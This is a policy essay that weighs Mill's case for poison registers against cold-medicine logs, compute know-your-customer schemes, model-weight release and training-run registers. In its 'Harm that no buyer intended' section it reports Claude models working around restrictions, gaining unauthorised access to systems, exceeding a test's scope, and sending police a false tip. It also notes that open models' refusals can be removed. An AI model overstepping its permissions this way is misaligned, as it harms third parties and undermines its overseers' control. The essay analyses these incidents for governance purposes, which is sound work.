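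If Smith was guilty, the register neither deterred her nor led to her conviction, even though she signed her real name. If she was innocent, its entries helped put her in danger of hanging. Her case doesn't show how many other people decided against poisoning someone because they would have had to sign. The article calls for a medical prescription for every sale of poison, arguing that a signature is "a very poor protection to the destined victim". But it also suggests that fear of detection keeps many people from trying poison, which was Mill's reason for wanting the signature.

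### Sales logs for cold medicine

We cannot learn from Britain's experience with arsenic whether a certificate would have worked better, because Parliament never required one for every sale. American states have come closer to making that comparison with pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines. Small illegal laboratories also use it as the main ingredient for making methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant.

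The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for the US Congress, compared the states' approaches to controlling cold medicine sales in *Drug Control* (2013). In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to require that customers show photo identification and that pharmacists keep the medicine behind the counter and log each sale. Federal rules in 2006 required a log nationwide and limited each customer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams a month.

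A log with a limit goes further than Mill's register, because the seller has to refuse a customer who has reached the limit. In other ways it is less strict. The customer gives a name and address and signs, but federal law doesn't require him to say why he wants the medicine or to bring a witness.

Thirty-five states passed their own restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006, so economists could compare changes in states that had acted with changes over the same months in states that had not yet acted. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2013; published version 2014) that the laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. The clearest reductions were among smaller laboratories, and total production capacity fell by about a quarter.

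Police found these laboratories in raids or by chance, so the estimate depends on how good they were at finding them. Some departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the logs, which may have raised the chance of discovery. If the laws halved the number of laboratories but made each one 10% more likely to be found, discoveries would fall by only 45%. The true reduction could therefore be somewhat larger than 36%.

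Methamphetamine use did not change noticeably. The economists measured it with workplace drug tests and hospital records, because surveys were too small and infrequent to follow each state month by month. Their main estimate of the effect on positive workplace tests was essentially zero, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of the usual rate. The hospital records were less precise but also showed no significant change. The price of a gram, about $49 before the laws, moved by less than $3, and purity did not fall. This is probably because users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, much of it from Mexico.

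These results don't isolate the effect of keeping a log. The state laws combined measures such as purchase limits, identification requirements and storage behind the counter, and only 24 of the 35 states required a log. The data also end in March 2008, just as the number of laboratories was starting to rise again.

### How buyers split their purchases

Police across the country reported about 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. (An incident can be a working laboratory, a dump site or a seizure of equipment.) Officials told GAO that incidents rose after 2007 mainly because makers had found a simpler method that used a single plastic bottle, and had learned to get round the purchase limits by dividing their buying among many people, a practice known as "smurfing".

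Suppose a maker wants 90 grams in a month, but each person can buy only 9. He can recruit ten people to buy 9 grams each, all showing genuine driving licences and signing their true names. Every entry in the log is accurate and nobody has exceeded the limit. To detect this, the police would have to know that the ten people were working together, which the log doesn't record.

This was less of a problem with arsenic, because a few pennies' worth could kill, so a murderer needed only one purchase and no accomplices. Methamphetamine makers need a steady supply of cold medicine. The people recruited to buy it have included students, homeless people and the elderly, and a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100.

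Electronic logs address a different way of evading the limit, in which one buyer goes from shop to shop. By the end of 2012, nineteen states had systems that added up a person's purchases across shops and alerted the seller to stop any sale that would exceed the limit. The main system covered eleven states in 2011, when it recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked 435,000 attempts.

False identification weakened these systems further. In 2012, police in Tennessee uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy 664 grams over nine months. The system had blocked them once. Eight people using their own names could have bought nearly as much, 648 grams, within the federal limit, but each name would have appeared month after month. The false names made that pattern much harder to see.

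Some police officers thought that blocking sales made their work harder. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that let people exceed the limit and reported them afterwards. An excessive purchase was an offence, so it gave police a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. Once the computer stopped the sale, there was no offence to investigate. Mill's two functions of government therefore conflicted in practice, since preventing the purchase removed some of the evidence police needed to find the laboratory.

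The logs still helped some investigations. A Tennessee task force set an alert on one man, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. In Iowa, investigators used past purchases to estimate how much pseudoephedrine a suspect had diverted. In both cases the police already suspected the buyer, and the log worked much as the poison book did in Smith's case.

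### Prescriptions instead of a log

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi did so in July 2010. GAO's figures for laboratory incidents allow a rough comparison with states that relied on logs.

| State | Rule | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Electronic log from 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | Electronic log from 2006 | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
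| Tennessee | Electronic log from 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Oregon | Prescription from 2006 | 632 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Mississippi | Prescription from 2010 | 561 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Washington | No prescription rule; electronic log from late 2011 | 962 | 240 | 46 | 33 |

The state figures are weaker evidence than they first appear that prescriptions worked and electronic logs didn't. Washington had no prescription rule, yet its incidents fell by 94% between 2005 and 2011, while neighbouring Oregon's fell by 95%. Oregon's numbers had also dropped by almost two thirds before its prescription rule began. Mississippi's fall in 2011 is doubtful because federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for much of that year, which removed one reason for local police to report what they found. Three of Mississippi's four neighbours recorded falls of more than half between 2009 and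 2011.

GAO tried to separate the effect of Oregon's rule from these other influences with a statistical model. It compared Oregon with other states before and after the change, adjusting for factors such as region, policing, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. In the model, the prescription rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of incidents. Two 2012 studies, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, had not found such a fall. GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in method and in the date of the data, and concedes that its model may leave out something important.

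Missouri may offer a fairer comparison, because some of its towns and counties required prescriptions and others did not. From 2010 to 2011, incidents rose by nearly 7% across the state but fell by almost half in the south-eastern area where most of the prescription ordinances applied. Makers may, however, have moved elsewhere in the state. Overall, the evidence suggests that prescriptions prevented more diversion than logs did, though the difference was probably smaller than Oregon's raw figures imply.

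People could also avoid a prescription requirement by buying in another state, which a log can help to reveal. In under a year, people with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states. People with Mississippi identification made over 172,000 in the states around them. Some of these buyers presumably had colds. But whenever Oregon police could trace the pseudoephedrine behind a laboratory incident, it had come from another state. Arkansas and Alabama later changed their laws so that people from Mississippi could not avoid its prescription rule by driving across the border.

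### The cost to honest buyers

Dobkin and colleagues did not measure how much the logs burdened ordinary customers. The evidence on prescription requirements is better but still thin. Sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine products in Mississippi, excluding Walmart's, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011, a drop of roughly three quarters. Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013) cites an industry-backed forecast that a national prescription rule would reduce use by 83%.

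Nobody knows how many of Mississippi's missing purchases were for legitimate use. Sales of phenylephrine, the usual substitute on open shelves, fell by about 6% in 2011, when they should have risen if people with blocked noses had switched to it. Some of the lost sales must have been going to laboratories, some buyers went to other states, and some people probably did without. A recall of several phenylephrine products makes the fall harder to interpret.

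The trouble and expense that led Mill to reject compulsory certificates were probably smaller in Oregon, where some patients got their prescriptions by telephone or fax. The state's pharmacy board received a few complaints at first and then none, and Mississippi's board reported none. But people who simply go without the medicine have little reason to complain, and GAO points out that people without insurance would probably pay more, so Mill's objection still partly applies to them.

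The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents the manufacturers, says more than 18 million American families rely on these medicines each year. It opposes prescription rules, and the manufacturers pay for the main electronic log, which would let them keep their trade. Druggists also stood to gain in the 1840s, when they backed poison controls that might bring them more of the trade. These interests don't make either group wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to gain from the rules.

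These rules did not reduce drug use, but how much that counts against them depends on their purpose. Mill would not let the state stop an adult from taking methamphetamine merely for his own good. However, the harm that laboratories do to others can justify state action. Between 2002 and 2011, police reported laboratories at places where more than 21,000 children were living or visiting. Laboratories also catch fire, and making each pound of the drug leaves five or six pounds of toxic waste. On the harm principle, a law that closed a third of the laboratories would be a gain even if users bought just as much of the drug from Mexico instead, provided the burden on people with colds was small enough.

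Later research is somewhat more favourable to controls on drug ingredients in general. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by James Cunningham's team, which associate such controls with lower drug purity and less demand for treatment. In a broader review, Giommoni concludes that the controls can reduce the supply, use and harms of methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine, but that some failed because suppliers found new sources or routes.

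The largest effect came from an action that did not involve ordinary shoppers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied a 1995 government effort to cut off the supply of methamphetamine's ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The effect was temporary. As federal rules closed one source after another, makers of the drug turned to those that remained, including cold medicine in ordinary shops.

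## Whether AI inputs are like poisons

Arsenic suited a register better than cold medicine does because of how criminals bought and used each of them. Whether Mill's reasoning carries over to AI depends on similar details about compute, model weights and training runs. It helps to restate the reasoning so that it could apply to any dual-use input:

1. The input has important legitimate uses.
2. A restriction on the input cannot fall only on the people who would misuse it.
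3. The feared harm comes from someone who obtained the input.
4. A record of the transaction would connect that person to the harm.
5. Keeping the record costs honest users little.

Therefore the state may require a register but should not ban the input.

Mill doesn't set the argument out this way, and he never states the third premise, probably because it seems obvious for murder by arsenic. The first two premises count against a ban, and the other three support a register. An input could therefore have many honest uses but be impossible to trace, in which case Mill's reasoning would support neither measure. Even if all five premises hold, a ban could be better if the misuse were catastrophic.

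### Compute

Compute has legitimate uses, since the same chips can train a model that reads X-rays or one that writes malicious software. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim call for closer oversight of compute but oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers renting American chips over the internet. They argue that American providers would lose business and China would concentrate on building its own supply. They are concerned with national advantage rather than the buyer's liberty, which is Mill's concern.

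Rented compute is easier to keep from a particular wrongdoer than arsenic was. A druggist who learned that his customer was a murderer could not take the arsenic back, but a cloud provider can cut a customer off during a training run. Chips sold outright are more like arsenic, because the seller cannot recall them or control how the buyer uses them.

Before cutting off a customer, a provider also has to know that he is doing or planning harm. Some providers sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Until somebody identifies the wrongdoer, a limit on renting chips burdens everyone who rents them, just as Mill says a limit on selling poisons burdens everyone who buys them.

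The person who uses AI to cause harm is not always the one who obtained the compute. A criminal gang that trains its own model to break into computers needs chips, so a register of customers would include the gang or someone acting for it. But a man who uses a commercial chatbot to plan his uncle's murder needs only an account, because the company that runs the chatbot obtained the compute. A perfect record of who rents chips would lead the police to the company, and they would then need its list of users.

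Compute also leaves no trace in the harm it helps to cause. When a chemist found arsenic in a body, the police knew to check sellers' poison registers. A computer attack may reveal what the attacker's software did, but not which chips trained the model used in the attack. Investigators would have to find the model and work out who trained it before the compute provider's records could help.

Those records would at least be good. Providers bill customers by the chip-hour, which converts easily into a number of operations, so they already know roughly how much compute each customer has used. Few companies have the most advanced chips. Egan and Heim name Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, Amazon and Oracle, all of which have far more staff to keep records than a village grocer who sold arsenic. The burden on honest customers depends on what else the provider has to ask them.

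### A pinch of arsenic and a large training run

So little arsenic could kill that a law ignoring small purchases would have missed most poisoners. But the most capable AI models have needed very large amounts of compute. In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested applying their scheme only from about the amount of compute used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Training at that scale cost an estimated $50 million. The scheme would have covered only a handful of models, and a student who rented eight chips for a weekend would have been exempt.

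The EU's REACH rules already require companies that make or import large amounts of a potentially hazardous substance to register with the European Chemicals Agency. In the blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, ldodds (2020) uses these rules in a thought experiment about AI. Although ldodds doesn't present it as a detailed proposal, the analogy fits large training runs better than Mill's poison book does, because the duty to register depends on quantity and falls on manufacturers and importers.

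However, Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models, which don't need massive amounts of compute, already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their scheme would miss these models. They decided against a threshold low enough to catch every model because it would burden industry heavily and produce too much information to be useful. Compute does resemble arsenic in the case of a small model that can help design a toxin, since a modest amount can be enough to cause harm.

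The compute needed for a given ability also falls as developers find more efficient methods. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today and the requirement drops by two thirds every year. After five years it takes about 4 × 10^22, so a threshold still set at 10^25 would be more than 200 times too high to catch it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing controls rest on a "Big Compute" view of AI that may not continue to hold. He expects smaller, decentralised, open-source models that are easier to train undetected.

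*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay in defence of open-source AI, goes further and calls limits on training compute impossible to enforce, because people around the world can link their computers and train a model together. It says that gamers' machines had more computing capacity than the world was then using for AI, and that their owners could join by installing a small piece of software. It concedes that such a large campaign would be difficult to organise.

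"Impossible" therefore seems too strong. Someone who has to recruit thousands of gamers to train a model that designs weapons faces a considerable obstacle and will find it hard to keep the project secret. The argument is more convincing for groups that don't mind being seen, such as volunteers who want to publish a model that someone else later misuses.

### Model weights

With model weights, the same ability can be both useful and harmful. The legal scholar Nita Farahany writes that a search for "chemistry" among downloadable models puts a person one click from knowing how to synthesise medicines or poisons. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that we want developers to make models that help discover drugs, and asked whether we still want those models if they might also help someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon.

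Daniel Ho of Stanford, whose argument Farahany summarises, calls the evidence of danger weak. Policymakers often cite an exercise in which undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design potential bioweapons. A design is far from a working weapon, and much of the case for controlling weights depends on how much a model can help someone turn one into the other.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can restrict the model fairly precisely by training it to refuse a request for a nerve agent but answer one about a painkiller. This resembles the Victorian proposal to sell arsenic only when mixed with something that gave it a distinctive taste, since honest buyers keep most of the value. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) supports restricting what toxin-predicting systems can do, partly because this could make them less dual-use.

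Publishing the weights removes most of this control. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* explains that users can modify an open model to undo its refusals, sometimes very easily, and that the developer can see little of what they do with it. A restriction that kept published weights from wrongdoers would have to keep them from everyone else too. In this respect, published weights are more like arsenic than a model offered through a company's website is.

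Model weights are hard to trace with a register because people can copy them. Suppose a developer gives its weights to 100 people and records all their names. Each month, everyone who has a copy gives one to two new people. After six months, 72,900 people have the weights, and the register lists about one in 700 of them. If an unlisted person misuses the model, the police can question the original 100, but they all still have their copies and none of them has hurt anybody.

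This couldn't happen with arsenic, because a farmer who gave half his packet to a neighbour had half as much left, and the police could ask where the rest had gone. Someone who gives away a copy of a model still has the original, so nothing is missing. A developer could perhaps put a hidden mark in each copy, so that a leaked copy showed who had first received it. But that would identify the person who leaked the weights, who may not have known what the eventual user planned.

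So Mill's reasons against a ban still apply to published weights, but his reason for a register mostly does not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes acting earlier, with a risk assessment that determines how openly a developer may release a model. It finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. If an official could refuse a release, the rule would be a licence in Friedman's sense, and Mill's paragraph about poisons would give it little support.

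The register could instead cover orders for chemicals. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* suggests that governments require companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders and cooperate with the police if someone tries to buy a dangerous toxin or its ingredients. Someone following a recipe from a copied model still needs to buy the chemicals, so a record of who ordered them can do much of what Mill wanted. It would do nothing about computer attacks, which don't require the attacker to order anything.

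How urgent this is depends on how soon the best models can be copied. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the best open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by about six months for several years, and finds this somewhat reassuring because six months gives time for warning and preparation. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, is more worried, and expects today's frontier risks to come eventually from open-source models unless someone intervenes. These views are compatible. A record of a company's users can help the police while only the company has the weights, but it loses much of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model.

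### Training runs

Mill relies most on the druggist, who records each sale and has no reason to hide a customer's crime. A training run has no seller, so the developer has to report its own activity, which it may have reason to hide. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can give a second account, but if it owns them, there may be no outside witness.

Training AI systems has legitimate uses. In *some rough notes on ai policy*, the blogger segyges says that most people who train AI systems are doing things that are certain to be harmless, and that training a system is ordinarily very different from selling access to one. He thinks that in extreme cases the law may reasonably regulate what people can train, provided it does so even-handedly. A hobbyist who trains a model to recognise birds and never shares it affects nobody else, so on Mill's principles the state would need a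 good reason even to ask about it.

Restrictions are hard to aim at harmful runs because developers themselves may not know what a run will produce. Egan and Heim point out that it is hard to predict how dangerous capabilities will arise. Someone who bought arsenic for rats knew what arsenic did, but a developer might honestly write "general assistant for office work" in a register and end up with a model that can also break into computers. The police would learn little about the danger from that entry, even though it was true when the developer wrote it.

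The person who causes the harm is also often not the one who trained the model. Investigators would learn from a record of the training run who built it, but they would still have to find out who used it and for what. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds that a powerful system's abilities increasingly come from more than its underlying models. Developers combine several models with other software, and the compute used to run the system matters too. The record of one training run may therefore describe only part of what caused the harm.

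A register of AI inputs would be more like Bentham's registers of births than Mill's register of poisons. A birth certificate records a person's existence and parents, which is useful to a government for many reasons, but people don't expect it to solve crimes the child later commits. A government could similarly use records of large training runs to learn which companies are building what, even if the records rarely identified a criminal.

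### Harm that no buyer intended

Mill's poisoner wants his victim dead, but an AI system can do harm that nobody wanted, and a register built to expose criminals does little about that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It calls most of them "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this means that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

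In one test on 18 July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It reached a site where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

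If the government had kept perfect registers of chip buyers and training runs, the entries would have led to Anthropic, which had no crime to hide and no plan that the fear of detection could have discouraged. In another case the user was a government body, which would probably look as respectable in a poison book as any customer could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had a model called Claude Mythos 5 look for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

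One reply is that a register can deter carelessness as well as murder. A company that skips precautions saves time and money, and the deterrence model can treat that saving as it treats the poisoner's gain. If investigators could trace an accident to the company and make it pay, some companies would take more care. But a register of purchases helps only if investigators can connect the accident to an entry. The Philadelphia police had no way of knowing that the tip came from an AI model, or whose model it was, until Anthropic told them.

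A better reply is that accidents call for a different record, of what the system did. Anthropic had such records, and much of what we know comes from them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. That search missed the fourth, from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. A company can search its transcripts for accidents nobody has noticed, whereas the police opened a druggist's book only when they suspected poison.

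If the law requires companies to keep these transcripts, they are preappointed evidence in roughly Bentham's sense. Their weakness is that the company keeps them about itself and decides when to read them and whom to tell. The Philadelphia police first heard about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the delay.

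The law can require companies to report sooner. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". LawAI warns that its scope is legally uncertain and depends on one definition. A false tip that ended up among the spam might well not count as a serious incident.

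Mill's principles probably allow such a duty. He thinks public authorities should guard against accidents. His example of a warning label wouldn't have helped here, though, because the police had not bought anything from Anthropic. As Glod notes, Mill also wants governments to spread power as widely as efficiency permits, while collecting information at the centre and sending it back out. An office that gathered reports of AI accidents and warned other developers would handle information in this way.

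A stricter reader of Mill might object that a company that keeps quiet about a past accident isn't causing any new harm. The two readings of the harm principle differ on this point. Under the general-prevention reading, which *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* credits to Lyons (1979), the state may interfere even with a refusal to help others if the interference prevents harm, so this reading could justify the duty to report.

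A check on buyers may still be useful in one case where no human intends harm. Egan and Heim consider an AI system that tries to rent more compute for itself, for instance to make copies. They want providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Unlike Mill's druggist, the provider would ask for a name in order to turn some customers away.

### Companies that sell and people who buy

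The other main objection is that Mill's argument concerns people who want to buy something, while the largest users of compute are companies that want to sell. Mill calls trade a social act in *On Liberty*, and in the same passage he discusses rules against adulterated food, sanitary precautions, and protection for workers in dangerous jobs. He says these involve liberty only in that it is generally better to leave people alone than to control them, and that society may in principle impose such controls. If a government required a company to test its models before selling them, the company could argue that the tests were useless or too expensive, but it could not claim the protection that Mill gives to a farmer buying arsenic.

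Mill is harder still on dealers in strong drink, because they profit when customers drink too much. He thinks this justifies restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe legitimate liberty. An AI company that made money from its customers' misuse would resemble these dealers, though most misuse presumably brings AI companies more trouble than revenue. Glod suspects that Mill would also defend regulating algorithms that nudge people into imprudent decisions. He bases this on Mill's remarks about people who profit from others' vices, such as the keepers of gambling-houses, and doesn't connect the point with poisons.

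You On AI Field Guide's *The Harm Principle Applied to AI* similarly contrasts a person who uses an AI system, whose liberty Mill would protect, with a system that influences hundreds of millions of people, which has no comparable claim to be left alone. This seems right about companies, but the entry oddly assigns obligations to the system. In Mill's terms, those obligations would belong to the people who build and sell it.

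The objection shows that Mill might allow more than a register for large developers, but not that he would allow a ban, because a ban on selling also affects buyers. He opposed the Maine Law because it interfered with people who wanted to buy alcohol. Doctors and programmers could complain on the same grounds if the state forbade a company to train a model they would have used.

Rules for sellers can also reduce the number of sellers. Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard's argument that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. Howard is talking about liability, which can cost much more than filling in a register. But Mill's case for leaving trade mostly free depends on buyers being able to go elsewhere, so he would have reason to care if reporting duties drove out small developers.

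Howard would rather regulate uses, especially in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* also supports regulating high-risk applications. This fits part of Mill's reasoning, since the harm usually happens when someone uses a model. The Carnegie Endowment objects that rules on use raise costs for users and so discourage adoption. On Mill's view, that cost matters more than a cost to the developer because it falls on buyers. A hospital that had to file a report every time a doctor used a model might reasonably prefer that the developer file one report before selling the model.

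Large training runs are usually commercial, because few people could spend $50 million on one without planning to sell the result. A person who rents a few chips therefore probably has the stronger claim to be left alone and would probably fall below any threshold set for the largest runs. A group of universities that trained a very large model and gave away the weights would be a harder case. The group would not be a trader, but Mill lets society control trade because a seller affects other people's interests, and a model that anyone can download for free may affect them at least as much.

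## Identity checks on customers who rent or buy computing power

Few developers can afford to build their own data centres, so most rent the chips for a large training run. The cloud provider is in much the same position as Mill's druggist. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim propose that the US government require these providers to identify their largest customers and keep records on them. In 2023, when they wrote, American providers could rent out advanced AI chips without verifying who the customer was.

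### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

The scheme would apply only to customers whose total use reached a set number of operations. Suppose the threshold is 10^25. The provider, which already counts chip-hours for its bills, would get a warning when a customer reached 5 × 10^24 operations and another at 8 × 10^24. If the provider had not finished its checks before the customer reached 10^25, it would have to cut the customer off. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

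The provider would record the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and senior managers. It would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and identification number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it. The customer would say in general terms what it wanted the compute for. The provider would check the answers against government registries and record whether it supplied the compute or refused.

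Most of this information would stay in the provider's files, as the entries in a druggist's book did. The provider would report to the government only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. The warning signs that Egan and Heim suggest include appearing on a US sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for much more compute than developers of leading models typically use.

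In some ways these checks are stronger than Mill's. A witness might know only the buyer's face, whereas a registry can confirm that a company exists and who runs it. The customer doesn't need to know anybody, so the scheme would not exclude newcomers as the Arsenic Act excluded strangers. A druggist could not check whether a farmer had rats, but the provider has some means of testing a customer's stated purpose. Even if it cannot see the customer's data, it knows how many chips the customer is using and how they are connected, which tends to differ between training a model and running one.

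Ownership is harder to establish. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok came to use advanced chips in a Norwegian data centre. The customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Nscale, the British company that rented out the chips, received 73% of its 2025 revenue from Spring but did not directly mention ByteDance in its filings for a US share sale. An investigator who had only Spring's genuine name and address might not have realised that ByteDance was using the chips.

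For most large developers, the scheme passes Mill's test of putting no material impediment in the buyer's way. A company about to spend $50 million on a training run can easily produce a certificate of incorporation. For some other customers, though, the scheme would work as a licence. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a provider to stop serving a customer that breaks the rules. They would also require providers to get a licence before supplying large amounts of compute to anyone on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. A customer that couldn't explain where its money came from might lose access too.

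Mill's objection to the clause against women in the arsenic bill can also be raised against the high-risk profile, since a company could fit the profile partly because one of its directors had a post at a research institute in a country the profile treats as a risk. The consequence is milder than it was for women in 1851, because the provider would report the company but not necessarily refuse to serve it.

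### What banks have spent on similar checks

Egan and Heim take banking as their model. US law requires banks to identify their customers and the customers' owners, look more closely at risky customers, watch accounts and report suspicious activity. At first these rules had the same weakness as the Arsenic Act. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

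Evasion increased as well. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split theirs into smaller amounts, which Congress later made a crime. Methamphetamine makers split their purchases of cold medicine in a similar way. A developer could also divide a project into parts that each fell below the compute threshold, or rent from several providers. This would probably be harder than splitting up cash, because developers prefer to train on a large number of chips wired together in one place. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other.

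The checks are expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that complying with rules against financial crime cost financial institutions $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The American figure is almost 180 times the $229 million the 2024 federal budget set aside for the agency that enforces the rules, so banks and, presumably, their customers bear nearly all of the cost.

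It is much less clear what this money achieved. Egan and Heim's summary of the banking rules includes no estimate of how much money laundering they prevented, how much criminal money the authorities recovered, or how many honest people the banks turned away. The rise in reports after 1985 can't substitute for these estimates, because a bank that fears a fine has a reason to report anything odd, even if no investigator reads the report. These figures are good evidence that companies will keep records once they expect penalties, but not that the records reduce crime.

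Checks on compute should at least cost far less in total than banks' checks, because so few customers would reach the threshold. Reviewing 100 of them at $4,500 each, the top of one range of estimates for banks, would cost $450,000.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would reach many more people. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who rent very little or only use a free trial. Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

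A separate duty would apply to large training runs. If a provider knew that a deal with a foreign customer could result in a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to report the deal. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. The duty could also arise partway through training, if new results gave the provider reason to believe the model would be more capable than planned. This partly addresses the problem that developers may not know beforehand what a run will produce.

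| Entry | Mill's register | Egan and Heim | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Buyer's name and address | Company, directors and beneficial owners | Foreign customer and beneficial owners, with payment and contact details |
| Time | Exact time of sale | Continuing record of use | Time of each access; planned dates of a large training run |
| Quantity | Precise quantity | Total operations | Estimated operations, for large training runs only |
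| Purpose | The buyer's stated reason | General description, compared with patterns of use | None for ordinary accounts |
| Independent check | A third person, if there is no prescription | Government registries | Documents or other methods that the provider chooses |

Reports of training runs come closest to Mill's register, since the customer could go ahead without waiting for an answer. The identity check is similar for customers who can prove who they are, but the provider would need procedures for refusing customers it couldn't identify or closing their accounts.

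Unlike Mill's druggist, the Secretary of Commerce could also forbid providers to serve a foreigner if there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the foreigner was using American services for cyberattacks. The Secretary could do the same to everyone in a country where a significant number of people were obtaining the services for attacks. An order would lapse after a year unless the Secretary renewed it. Mill's principles probably allow cutting off a known attacker, but an order against a whole country would shut out people who had attacked nobody.

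The proposal does not seem to have been adopted as of late 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as not enacted. The part about training runs depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But the identity checks go back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021.

### Objections from the industry

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. It argued that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so Americans would have to identify themselves too. The proposal supports this argument, because it would require providers to use reasonable diligence to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be American.

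The coalition also thought the definition of a cloud service was so vague that it might include blog hosting, and warned against making everyone "get a license to use the Internet". The warning overstates the problem by the definitions used here, since the law would let anyone with proof of identity open an account unless the Secretary had issued an order against them. But if blog hosting did count, the rule would burden many people who had no use for AI chips.

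Commerce and the coalition gave very different figures for the cost of a check. Commerce estimated that each one would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks took between 31 and 210 days to review a customer, at a cost of $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for these reviews. A bank's review of a large corporate client is also presumably more thorough than a check on someone renting a small server. According to the law firm DWT, Commerce believed that providers were already taking many of the required steps. If so, the added cost would be smaller.

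Whichever estimate is closer, the burden depends mainly on how much the customer is buying. Even $4,500 is less than a hundredth of 1% of the cost of a $50 million training run. But if a student in Kenya rents a server for $5 a month and the provider passes on the $39, he has to pay the equivalent of nearly eight months' rent before he can start. That could stop him from renting the server at all. Egan and Heim's threshold would exempt him.

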